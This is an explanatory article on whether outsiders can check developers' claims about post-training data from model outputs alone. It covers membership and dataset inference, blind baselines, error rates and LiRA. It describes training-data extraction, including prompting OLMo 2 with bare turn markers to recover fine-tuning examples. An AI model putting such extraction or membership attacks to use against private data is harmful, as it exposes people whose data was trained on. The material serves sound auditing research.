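# Can outsiders verify claims about a model's post-training data from its outputs alone?

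## What developers claim about post-training data, and what an outsider can see

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Developers train it in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Post-training covers all later training, which uses shorter runs on smaller, more carefully chosen data to turn the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and works through problems.

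Companies that post-train models make public claims about the data they used. One names its datasets, another promises that it left out customers' chats, and another denies having copied a competitor's model. Few of them publish the data. An auditor, meaning any outsider who wants to check such a claim, usually has only the model's outputs. How much those outputs reveal depends first on how the developer used the data in training.

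### One prompt through post-training

Take a prompt that could turn up at any stage: "Write an SQL query that lists each customer once, with their latest order."

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer pairs the prompt with a finished answer and trains the model to reproduce it. With *q* for the prompt, *y*ₜ for the answer's *t*-th token and π for the probability the model assigns, training lowers this quantity:

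$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q)$$

Zhang, Liu and Wei explain in *WildTrace* (2026), a benchmark for detecting post-training data, that the sum usually covers only the answer, with the prompt serving as context. The most direct trace is therefore a higher probability for this exact query, including its odd table aliases. Repeating the example in training strengthens that trace, and developers do repeat their data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on one of NVIDIA's open models, describes an SFT run of about three passes over the data.

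Preference training needs two answers to the prompt and a label for the better one. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe how NVIDIA made such a dataset. Two models from a pool of 17 answer each prompt, three to five people independently rate which answer is better and by how much, and the team averages the three ratings that agree best. A developer can then train a reward model on the labels and use reinforcement learning to push the main model towards answers that score well. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves, lowering

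$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid q)}\right)$$

Here *y*⁺ is the preferred answer, *y*⁻ the rejected one, π_ref a fixed reference model (normally the model before this stage), σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β a constant that limits the drift from π_ref. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while both SQL queries become less likely, provided the rejected one drops faster. An auditor who checks whether the model assigns the preferred query an unusually high probability may therefore be measuring the wrong thing. Training with a reward model leaves even less evidence, because the final model need not be trained on either answer. It picks up only general preferences from them, such as for short queries or for comments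 in code.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the developer supplies a prompt and a checker but no answer. Here the checker is a program that runs the query on a small database and compares the rows. The model writes its own attempts, sixteen per prompt in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and makes the above-average attempts more likely. If all sixteen pass or all sixteen fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the method, says reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". The trace in the model's outputs is therefore that it gets such queries right more often, in wording that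 was already its own.

Distillation refers more to the source of the answers than to a separate training stage. If another model, the teacher, wrote the SQL query in the SFT pair, the training works the same way, but the student may also pick up the teacher's phrasing, formatting and characteristic mistakes. The teacher can be a competitor's model or the developer's own.

Developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work, according to *What Broke & Why*. The stages also differ greatly in size. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2, a fully open model, on 939,000 SFT examples, 378,000 preference pairs and 29,900 RLVR samples.

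Zhang and colleagues measured how detectable single examples remain after training at that sort of scale. They trained an open 7-billion-parameter base model through all three stages, using 2.15 million SFT examples, 260,000 preference pairs and 170,000 reinforcement-learning prompts, and held back some examples of each kind for comparison. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detection score ranks a random trained-on example above a random held-back one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The best score they tried had an average AUC of about 0.66 after SFT, 0.52 after DPO and 0.50 after reinforcement learning. Single examples therefore left a faint trace after SFT and practically none after the other two stages, though pooling many examples can give a different result.

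### Five kinds of claim

Many of the claims now come from summaries of training content that the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish. These summaries tend to give little detail. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that grades them, found 80 and listed another 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. The claims still fall into recognisable types, and what an auditor would have to show depends on the type.

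Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), which covers a reasoning model released in June 2026, makes a detailed claim of inclusion, meaning a claim that certain data was used. Conversation logs from consumer Copilot users who had not opted out "were used as inputs for reinforcement learning rollouts during post-training", and also as context in SFT and as training data for reward models. The logged replies were not SFT targets. This kind of inclusion is about the hardest to detect from outside, because the model was not trained to imitate the logs and the auditor doesn't have them. *Olmo 3* (2025), by contrast, names the Allen Institute's post-training datasets, called Dolci, for each stage. The datasets are public, so anyone can draw examples from them and test the model.

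Exclusion is the reverse. "We do not use our users' private personal data or user interactions", Apple writes of the training of its 2026 foundation models. Other exclusions are much narrower than they sound. Microsoft states that it did not use interaction data "from the model itself", in the same document that describes the Copilot logs. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) likewise answers "no" for interactions with the model and "yes" for its other products, with ChatGPT and Codex as the examples. Both pairs of statements can be true together. An auditor who tested the first as though it meant "no user chats" would be testing something nobody claimed. (Exclusion is also harder to prove than inclusion, because a test that finds nothing may simply be weak.)

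Claims about composition give proportions. For example, Wang and colleagues report that their preference dataset is 46.0% general prompts, 21.9% code, 19.9% multilingual and 12.2% science and mathematics. But the team left out ties when training its reward models, and ratings in the multilingual part cluster around a tie, unlike those in the other parts. The multilingual share of the data used to train the reward models was therefore probably below 19.9%. A test on a trained model estimates the mixture used in training, which may differ from the mixture reported for the dataset.

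The same paper is unusually detailed about its annotators. It claims there were more than 6,400 of them, from 77 countries and regions, with the company Translated running the multilingual part and Scale AI the rest. Commercial developers disclose far less. OpenAI, for example, mentions "experienced professionals" who created data on real-world knowledge work, but doesn't give their number or countries. Older descriptions were more specific. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, repeat a claim that Filipino and Bangladeshi nationals made up half of OpenAI's crowd workers, though that is weak evidence about who labels data for a 2026 model.

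The last kind of claim is about source, meaning which models, if any, wrote the training answers. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) says "We don't distill from other labs". The technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), limits the denial to "third-party models" and describes self-distillation as part of the recipe. The official summary is narrower still. It says that Microsoft did not use publicly available general-purpose models "to create synthetic outputs for direct training", and that its own internal models served as teachers for mathematics, science and software engineering. The word "direct" leaves open whether an outside model helped with filtering or grading, although the graders Microsoft lists are its own. The denial is important because Microsoft also states that a model generated every SFT answer, so the dispute could only be about which model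 did.

Other developers make fewer denials. OpenAI names its own GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 as sources of synthetic data and adds unnamed "third-party models". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists commercially available models by type but does not name them. These disclosures contain few claims that a test could contradict.

Developers also change their claims and their models after release. On launch day the programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied down Microsoft's statement that it had trained MAI-Thinking-1 on "enterprise grade, clean and commercially licensed data". In the version of the announcement updated six days later, that sentence says "clean, traceable and enterprise-grade data" and no longer mentions licensing. Microsoft's summary gives 2 June 2026 as the model's release date and July 2026 as the latest date of its training data, so it can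 hardly describe the June weights alone. Before running any tests, an auditor has to establish the claim's exact wording, its date and the model version.

### What the auditor can see

The lowest level of access is text only, where the auditor sends prompts and reads replies. Sampling replies this way can't reveal a change in the probability of a long answer. Suppose the SQL answer runs to 200 tokens and the untrained model gives each token a probability of 0.80, so the whole answer has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. If training raises each token's probability to 0.85, the answer becomes about 180,000 times more likely, but its probability is still under 10⁻¹⁴. An auditor would almost certainly never sample it, before or after training. An auditor who could see the token probabilities would see the difference from a single query.

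Token probabilities are the next level of access, and most membership tests require at least that much access. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, assume that an outsider can get them from open weights or a suitable programming interface. An interface may report probabilities for text the model has just written but not for text the auditor supplies. This restriction matters because, in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the faint signal after SFT came mainly from scoring supplied text. Scores based on generated text stayed between 0.47 and 0.57.

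The label "black-box" is misleading here because researchers often use it for any method that works without the model's weights, including many that need token probabilities. Someone with only a chat window can't see those probabilities, so they can't compute even a score based solely on the model's own output, such as the perplexity of a generated answer (a measure of how improbable its tokens were).

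A fine-tuning service lets an auditor train a model further without holding its weights. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) used one such service, Tinker, to train small add-on modules for an open NVIDIA model, one per dataset. An auditor could do the same with a suspect dataset to get a version of the model that was certainly trained on it. The service cannot remove data from earlier training, so the auditor would need another source for a version that was certainly not trained on the dataset.

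Open weights let outsiders see a model's full output probabilities and control its exact input. Barbero and colleagues used that control to prompt OLMo 2 with only the special markers that open a user's turn, which developers normally introduce only in post-training. They sampled a million continuations, and many were close copies of supervised fine-tuning examples. One reproduced a multiple-choice arithmetic problem with different wrong options. Its similarity to the original was 0.70 by plain string comparison and 0.99 by a comparison of meaning. Closed services do not normally give users this control over the input, and the team could confirm the matches only because OLMo 2's training data is public.

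If the developer has also published earlier checkpoints or the full recipe, the auditor can obtain a reference model with known training data, which shows what a score looks like without the suspect documents. Banaei and colleagues tested this by inserting documents into a late pretraining stage of a small OLMo 2 model. They measured how many matched pairs, one document trained on and one not, an auditor needs to detect training on a collection 80% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate. The auditor needs 87 pairs with the published earlier checkpoint as the reference, 14 with a model retrained from the recipe in a different data order, and 13 with an exact twin, which no real auditor would have.

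Training records are the highest level of access, and some claims can't be checked without them, however good the statistical methods are. Shen, Liu and colleagues argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) that nobody can tell by querying a model whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether a company reported its annotators' pay correctly. Closer access to a model does not necessarily include the records, since testing a partly trained model is different from reading its dataset. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that outside groups would assess its models during training, but it set no terms for their access (Constantin, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, 2026).

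For the leading closed models in 2026, an auditor should plan on seeing only part of the text a model generates. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, treats the model's exact reasoning traces as information to protect from outsiders, so the auditor cannot count on seeing the reasoning behind an answer. Access to token probabilities and fine-tuning varies by provider and model, so an auditor whose test relies on either must first check the provider's current documentation.

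| Kind of claim | Published example | Test that addresses it | Access the test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Copilot logs served as reinforcement-learning prompts (Microsoft) | Membership inference for one example; dataset inference for a whole set | Candidate data and token probabilities for supplied text, preferably with a reference model; text can be enough if the data's owner planted a mark |
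| Exclusion | No user interactions in training (Apple) | The same tests, run by someone who holds the excluded data; a hit counts against the claim, a miss proves little | As for inclusion |
| Composition | 19.9% of the preference data is multilingual (Wang and colleagues) | Property inference | Many text samples, plus reference models trained on known mixtures |
| Annotators | More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions (Wang and colleagues) | Comparison of the model's preferences with those of known groups | Text, or reward-model scores where available; training records for pay and consent |
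| Source | "We don't distill from other labs" (Microsoft AI) | Distillation attribution | Text from the model and from each candidate teacher; token probabilities help |

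## Turning a claim into a test with a known error rate

Suppose a company says it did not fine-tune its model on a certain set of 5,000 customer-service dialogues, and the owner of the dialogues doubts it. The owner finds that the model gives the dialogues high probabilities. This means little on its own, because customer-service dialogues are repetitive, and a model trained without them might give them equally high probabilities. The owner needs to know how often that would happen.

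### The claim as a pair of hypotheses

A statistical test compares two hypotheses. The null hypothesis, H₀, is that the developer trained the model without the dialogues, and the alternative, H₁, is that the training data included them. The auditor measures a test statistic, such as the model's average loss on the dialogues. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the text, so text that the model predicts well has a low loss. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if H₀ is true.

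Suppose the auditor had 99 other models, trained the same way but without the dialogues, and the suspect model's loss was lower than all of theirs. If H₀ were true, the suspect model would be one more model of the same kind, with a 1 in 100 chance of having the lowest loss, so p = 0.01. An auditor who decided beforehand to flag any model with p ≤ 0.01 would have a false positive rate of 1%. The chance that the developer is telling the truth also depends on how plausible the accusation was before the test, so it may not be 1%.

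H₀ has to match the claim's wording, which takes care when the claim is about post-training. Banaei and colleagues inserted their documents into OLMo 2's pretraining and then ran the full official post-training recipe. Afterward, 89% of the average rise in the documents' log-probability remained. So a high score on a finished model may come from a copy in the pretraining data, in which case "we did not fine-tune on it" is still true. If the developer has released the base model, the auditor can check whether the dialogues already scored unusually well before post-training.

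Claims about composition and source fit the same scheme. H₀ could be that 19.9% of the preference data is multilingual, or that no outside model wrote the training answers. In each case the auditor has to know how the test statistic is distributed when H₀ holds.

### Why an outsider lacks the false positive rate

An outsider doesn't have the 99 comparison models used in the example. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) base their argument on this lack in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. They consider a data owner who wants to convince a third party, such as a judge, that a developer trained on the owner's data.

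They first make H₀ precise, since "the data was not in the training set" covers endlessly many possible training sets. Suppose the developer has collected a dataset *D* that includes the disputed data *x*. The developer tosses a coin, removes *x* or keeps it, and trains the model. H₀ is the world in which the developer removed *x* and trained on the remainder, *D*₀. The false positive rate is then

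$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\left[\,T(f, x) \in S\,\right]$$

where *f* is the trained model, *T* the test statistic and *S* the range of values that the auditor treats as a hit. The data *x* stays fixed, and the probability runs over repeated trainings without it. To estimate it, the auditor would have to train such models. But the outsider doesn't know the rest of *D*, usually doesn't know the training procedure, and could seldom afford to repeat it for a large model. The outsider has one model, which may or may not come from the H₀ world, and can't learn from it how often models in that world would produce a hit. Without a bound on the false positive rate, the owner has no proof to offer.

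Researchers have tried to get around this by counting false alarms on other texts that were certainly not in the training data, such as articles published after training ended. But this count averages over texts, while the formula averages over training runs. In a toy example from Zhang, Das and colleagues, a model not trained on *x* has a loss on *x* of 0 in half of training runs and 1 in the other half, while its loss on every other text outside the training data is always 1. A rule that flags any loss below 0.5 would wrongly flag *x* in half of these runs, yet the count on other texts would give a false positive rate of zero. Newer articles also differ from older ones in topic and style, which causes further errors.

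Other researchers compare texts from just before and just after the model's cutoff date. This reduces differences between the two groups but covers only texts from a narrow window. The stated cutoff may also be wrong, and if the developer scraped the source a year earlier, even the earlier texts were not in the training data.

Another proposal is to compare a published text with versions that its author might have published instead, such as earlier drafts. Drafts tend to be less polished, so they aren't a fair comparison. Other web pages also discuss the published version. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that included "Leo Osborne", and a developer removed every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training data. The model would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than "Leo Osborne" in the same passages, because it learned the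 name from encyclopedia pages, reviews and fan sites, and the test would wrongly indicate that it was trained on the books.

Zhang, Das and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence instead: a random string that the owner planted in the data before release, a watermark in the data, and a long, unpredictable passage that the model reproduces verbatim when given a short prompt.

Their argument is hard to answer for a closed model, but it is weaker when the developer has published nearly everything. For OLMo 2, Banaei and colleagues found that a model retrained from the published recipe worked almost as well as an exact twin. However, that model was trained on the official data mixture, which an outsider working from a written description would have to guess. Cost is a smaller obstacle for post-training than for pretraining because the runs are short, but outsiders know just as little about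 a closed developer's data.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, respond by changing the question. They take a list of suspect examples and aim to return a shorter list in which, on average, no more than a chosen share of entries is wrong. For each suspect they compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of known unseen examples that look at least as familiar to the model}}{1 + \text{number of known unseen examples}}$$

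and then apply a standard correction for testing many hypotheses at once. Averaging over texts is legitimate here, provided that the known unseen examples and the innocent suspects come from the same distribution. The guarantee depends on that condition. Yet one of the sources that the paper suggests for unseen examples is text written after the model's cutoff, which is the very practice that the critics reject. The method also misses a great deal when it has to be strict. With a permitted error share of 10%, it found between 0.5% and 6% of the training examples, depending on the model and the score.

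### Distribution shift and blind classifiers

The condition about a common distribution is easy to violate. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined eight published collections that researchers had used to evaluate membership tests. Each contains members (examples from the training data) and non-members. Das and colleagues built "blind" classifiers that try to tell the two apart from the text alone, without querying the model, so they can't be detecting traces of training. The classifiers matched or beat the best published results on all eight collections. The table covers five of the collections, and its detection rates are the share of members that a method catches.

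| Collection | Members / non-members | Measure | Best membership test | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 / after 2023 | Detection at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 had memorised / books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv, all against one month | Papers from before March 2023 / from March 2023 | Detection at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
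| arXiv, month against month | Papers from February 2023 / from March 2023 | Detection at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | English image captions / captions machine-translated into English | Detection at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |

The classifiers are crude. On WikiMIA, one extracts the dates in each passage and checks whether the latest falls before 2023. It catches 52.3% of members, more than the best membership test. The 94.7% comes from a classifier that looks only at which words occur. For the first arXiv collection, the team guessed that a paper was a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. Even papers from consecutive months differ. Those from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting command for a conference whose deadline fell in March.

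These results mean we can't tell from such collections whether the membership tests detect training data, because a test that only recognises old text would also score well on them. To find out, we need members and non-members that differ only in whether the model trained on them.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the computational linguistics conference ACL, describes a way to get comparable members and non-members. Developers shuffle their data before pretraining, so examples from early and late in a run come from the same pool. If a developer has published the data order and a checkpoint from partway through the run, the examples before that point are members for that checkpoint and those after it are non-members. On such a split for Pythia, a family of open models, blind classifiers scored AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, close to chance, as they should. Six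 common membership tests then scored between 0.487 and 0.513 on models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, none significantly better than chance.

The methods did poorly here, although they had seemed to work reasonably well on WikiMIA. This result is limited because the standard errors were about 0.013, so the experiment could have missed an AUC of 0.52, and because the models had seen each example about once, during pretraining. The paper also cites other work in which tests that used much more compute, with many reference models trained for the purpose, did succeed on pretraining data.

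*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison for post-training data. It took members and non-members from several stages of OLMo 2's training and matched them by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. Its blind classifier averaged an AUC of 0.50. The best of 15 membership tests that need no labelled examples averaged 0.68, but curated school and competition mathematics raised that average. Without it, the better tests averaged 0.55 on post-training data and exactly 0.50 on preference data. One set of reinforcement-learning problems with worked solutions, drawn from the GSM8K collection of school mathematics, scored 0.90. OLMo 2 was also trained on GSM8K at an earlier stage, so that score is weak evidence that reinforcement learning left the trace.

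The same team then repeated the tests with members that they had not matched to the non-members. AUCs changed by up to 0.42, with some rising and others falling. On one collection of mathematical web pages, the shift raised the AUC of a simple perplexity test by 0.29 and lowered that of a compression-based variant by 0.31. An auditor therefore can't correct for distribution shift by subtracting a fixed amount.

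Shift also affects tests that compare whole datasets. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025), researchers compared posts from the same blogs, and small differences in topic caused many false positives. To address this, they generated synthetic held-out text. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) reports that, on small datasets, the difference between real and synthetic text hid the trace of training. The test missed nearly all of the data the model had trained on and gave the right answer in only 12 of 32 cases.

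An auditor can run two checks before trusting a result. The first is to train a blind classifier on the suspect data and the held-out set, and to stop if it can tell them apart. The second is to run the whole test on a model that cannot have seen the suspect data, as *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes for models of spreadsheet-like data. Any "detection" on that model must come from the data itself, so only a stronger signal from the target model counts as evidence.

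Neither check covers everything. Banaei and colleagues found that adding many arXiv papers to the training data also raised the log-probability of arXiv papers that the model never saw, by 0.042 per token on average. Training on a given paper added only another 0.023. When they compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, the test wrongly classified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Comparing the target with a model from before the disputed training would not reveal this problem, because the rise comes from the target's own training on similar text. For the customer-service dialogues, the owner would need held-out dialogues from the same service and period. Otherwise, the test could wrongly implicate a developer that had trained on another company's dialogues.

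### How many accusations would be right

Even a test with a well-measured error rate can produce mostly false accusations. Suppose auditors test 1,000 models, of which 50 used a certain dataset. The test catches 60% of the models that used it and wrongly flags 5% of those that did not. It flags 30 of the 50 users and about 48 of the 950 others, so only 39% of its accusations are right. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and the same 60% detection rate, there would be about one false accusation beside the 30 true ones. In general, if *b* is the share of models that used the data,

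$$\text{share of accusations that are right} = \frac{b \cdot \text{TPR}}{b \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-b) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of users that the test catches.

Real tests don't keep their detection rate when the auditor tightens the threshold. For single documents that OLMo 2 saw once, Banaei and colleagues got an AUC of 0.767 with the exact twin as their reference. At a false positive rate of 1% their main test caught just 3.8% of the training documents. If 5% of the candidates are training documents, 17% of the flagged ones are genuine; if half are, 79%; if one in 500 is, 0.8%. At a false positive rate of 0.1% the test caught 0.19%. With 5% genuine candidates, that makes about 9% of the accusations right, so the stricter threshold gave worse evidence. (Their numbers are much better for short, formulaic posts with a separate threshold for each kind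 of text.)

The false positive rate may also be wrong. LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, is a leading membership test that addresses the missing-models problem. The auditor trains many "shadow" models, half with the example and half without, and checks which group the target's score resembles more. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) gave their auditor 256 shadow models, data from the right distribution and a good guess at the architecture. They set the decision threshold from the shadow models alone, whereas earlier evaluations had used the target model's own training data, which no outsider has.

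The team aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001%. On image classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, trained with ordinary measures against overfitting, the actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied widely between models. When one candidate in ten was a training example, 91% of the examples LiRA flagged were training examples, but this fell to 67% when only one in a hundred was. When the team fine-tuned a pretrained model instead, the 91% figure fell to 71%. Setting the threshold on the target's own data had given 100% in every case. These were image and shopping-record models, so the percentages don't carry over to language models. But an auditor who trains reference models to audit a chatbot has the same difficulty setting the threshold, and will usually know less about the target than this team's auditor did.

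Nobody knows what share of developers used a given dataset, so it is better for an auditor to report how often a positive result would be correct under several plausible shares. Suppose a test flags 60% of the models that used the data and 5% of those that didn't. If one model in twenty used the data, 39% of the flagged models did; if half used it, 92% did. Other evidence, such as a leaked file list, can justify raising the assumed share from one in twenty towards half.

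The auditor should also choose the test in advance. Fifteen independent tests, each with a 5% false positive rate, would produce at least one false alarm 54% of the time. Membership scores are correlated, so fifteen of them would do so less often, but an auditor who tries them all and reports the best one still has an error rate above 5%. Trying several datasets or model versions and reporting the best result raises the error rate too.

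### What a negative result leaves open

A positive result can refute the claim "we did not use X" if the held-out set is sound and the false positive rate is low. It does not necessarily show that anyone lied, since X may have been included unnoticed as part of another dataset.

A negative result is much weaker evidence. In the example with 1,000 models, the test leaves about 922 unflagged, and 20 of those used the data. A negative result therefore lowers the probability that a given model used the data from 5% to 2.2%, which is still useful evidence. The single-document test on OLMo 2 catches only 3.8% at a 1% false positive rate, so a negative result lowers the same 5% to just 4.9% and gives a developer's claim almost no support. A report of a negative result should include the test's power, meaning its chance of detecting the data had the developer used it.

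Claims of inclusion have the opposite problem. If Microsoft says it used Copilot logs as reinforcement-learning prompts and a membership test on those logs finds nothing, the result is not evidence against the claim.

To support an exclusion claim, the auditor has to reverse the hypotheses, so that H₀ is "the developer trained on X", and show that training on X would almost certainly have produced a hit. With open weights or a fine-tuning service, the auditor can train a model on X and measure how often the test detects it. The detection rate depends on how heavily the developer would have used the data. For arXiv papers in OLMo 2, Banaei and colleagues detected about 6% of papers the model had seen once, 14% of those seen twice, 41% of those seen four times and 79% of those seen eight times, at a 1% false positive rate, though the last figures rest on only about 100 pairs of papers each.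 A negative result from such a test is fair evidence that the model did not see a paper eight times, but very weak evidence that it never saw the paper at all.

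## Testing whether a known dataset was used for fine-tuning

The owner of the 5,000 customer-service dialogues has an advantage over most auditors because they already hold the suspect data. They can score every dialogue with the suspect model and look for signs that the model has seen it. A single dialogue rarely gives a clear answer, but thousands of weak scores together can, provided the owner has a fair baseline to compare them with.

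### Scores for a single example

The simplest score is the model's loss. For a prompt *q* and an answer *y* of *n* tokens, the target model *T* (the one under suspicion) has an average loss of

$$\ell_T = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q)$$

The loss is summed over the response but not the prompt, as is usual in SFT. A low loss may just mean that the text is easy to predict. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed how misleading a low loss can be. They trained an image classifier on half of the CIFAR-10 photographs and used the loss to guess which photographs were in that half. The guesses were right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest losses, where the guesses should have been most reliable, only 48% were training examples. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test identified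 none of the training examples.

An auditor can correct for difficulty by subtracting the target's loss from that of a reference model *R* that has not seen the example:

$$s = \ell_R - \ell_T$$

The best reference is usually the base model the developer started from. A dialogue made of stock phrases has low loss under both models, so its score stays near zero.

This score still mixes the effect of training on a particular text with the effect of learning its subject and style. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model, Pythia-2.8B, on 10,000 educational texts for three passes. The loss fell by 0.393 per token on the training texts and by 0.331 on unseen texts from the same source, so about 84% of the improvement came from learning the subject and style, which helps on any similar text.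 The loss on a few words typical of the subject also fell so much that those words dominated the average.

Chen and colleagues slide a short window along the text and report the share of positions where the fine-tuned model has a lower loss than the base model. An extreme token can then affect only the few windows that contain it. Over eleven datasets, this method had an average AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best older method. At a 1% false positive rate, it correctly identified 14.6% of the training examples, up from 5.2%. The auditor needs the loss of every token in the text they supply.

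LiRA goes further by working out how likely the target's loss would be in each of its two groups of shadow models:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\ell_T;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\ell_T;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

Here 𝒩 is the height of a bell curve with the given mean and variance, "in" refers to the shadow models trained on the example, and "out" refers to the others. Suppose the "in" models have an average loss of 1.9 on a dialogue and the "out" models 2.1, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the target's loss is 1.9, the ratio is about 7.4, so a model trained on the dialogue is that many times as likely to have this loss as a model that wasn't. At a loss of 2.0 the ratio is 1, and the test can't distinguish the two cases. If the two curves are right, no other rule based on this loss can catch more training examples at the same false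 positive rate.

### Why fine-tuning data leaks more

Even LiRA does poorly on pretraining data. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text and used 128 of them as references for each attack. When the target was trained for one pass over a dataset of the usual size for its parameter count, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. For one model, 287 of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be training data were not in the training set. Doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

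The same experiments help explain why fine-tuning is different. The team trained one small model for a single pass over a full dataset and another for two passes over half of it, so that both processed the same number of tokens. The AUC was 0.620 for the first model and 0.744 for the second. In another run, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Texts that a model saw late in training were also easier to detect than those it saw early. Developers typically repeat an SFT dataset and use it near the end of training, so both effects apply. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that fine-tuning sets are far smaller and developers often go over them several times. But it adds that LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small add-on matrices, may reduce memorisation.

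Repetition makes a model improve more on its training examples than on new ones, and LiRA seems to detect that gap. Jebreel and Sánchez found that LiRA's success closely followed the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss. A developer can compute this ratio from its own records without running an attack, but an outsider usually can't.

Training on a small dataset doesn't by itself make its examples easy to detect. With a single training pass, Hayes and colleagues got their highest AUC, 0.753, at about a million examples, and lower values for much smaller and much larger datasets. Extra passes raised the AUC but didn't improve detection at very low false positive rates, and sometimes made it worse. An auditor who wants to accuse someone needs confident detections, and a test with an AUC near 0.8 can produce very few of them.

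Large commercial SFT runs probably fall between the two cases. The average of 0.839 comes from models that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on one dataset at a time, while the best score in *WildTrace* averaged about 0.66 after a large, mixed SFT run. A company that fine-tunes an open model on a few thousand dialogues is therefore much easier to audit than one that adds the same dialogues to a general assistant's training mixture.

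### When the auditor has only text or only the questions

If the model's interface returns only text, the auditor can see how closely the model completes a suspect example. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, give the model the first half of an example, sample 50 continuations, and compare each with the real second half. Their main measure is

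$$\text{Cov}_L(g, y) = \frac{\text{tokens of } y \text{ inside a run of at least } L \text{ tokens that also occurs in } g}{\text{tokens in } y}$$

where *g* is a generated continuation and *y* the real ending. Suppose a real ending has 40 tokens, *L* is 5, and a continuation shares one run of seven tokens and another of five. Its coverage is 12/40, or 0.30. The auditor then combines the 50 values, for example by taking the highest, since even one close reproduction may be informative.

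Hallinan and colleagues tried this on the fine-tuning data of TÜLU, a family of open assistants. Coverage had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.85, depending on the model, against 0.77 to 0.92 for the plain loss, so losing access to probabilities lowered the AUC by only 0.05 to 0.07. But the non-members came from other instruction datasets that TÜLU's developers had considered and left out, so the two groups may differ in style as well as membership. When the team subtracted a smaller model's loss to correct for difficulty, the AUC fell to between 0.54 and 0.68. We would expect this drop if the non-members were harder text, but if the smaller model had trained on the same data, subtracting its loss would also cancel out a real trace of membership.

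Their results on Wikipedia strengthen the suspicion. For GPT-4o, coverage had an AUC of 0.83 when the members were articles from before 2017 and the non-members were different articles from after March 2024. The AUC fell to 0.55 when the team compared old and new versions of the same articles. Two versions of an article share much of their wording, which itself makes them harder to tell apart, but differences in topic and date probably account for a good part of the 0.83.

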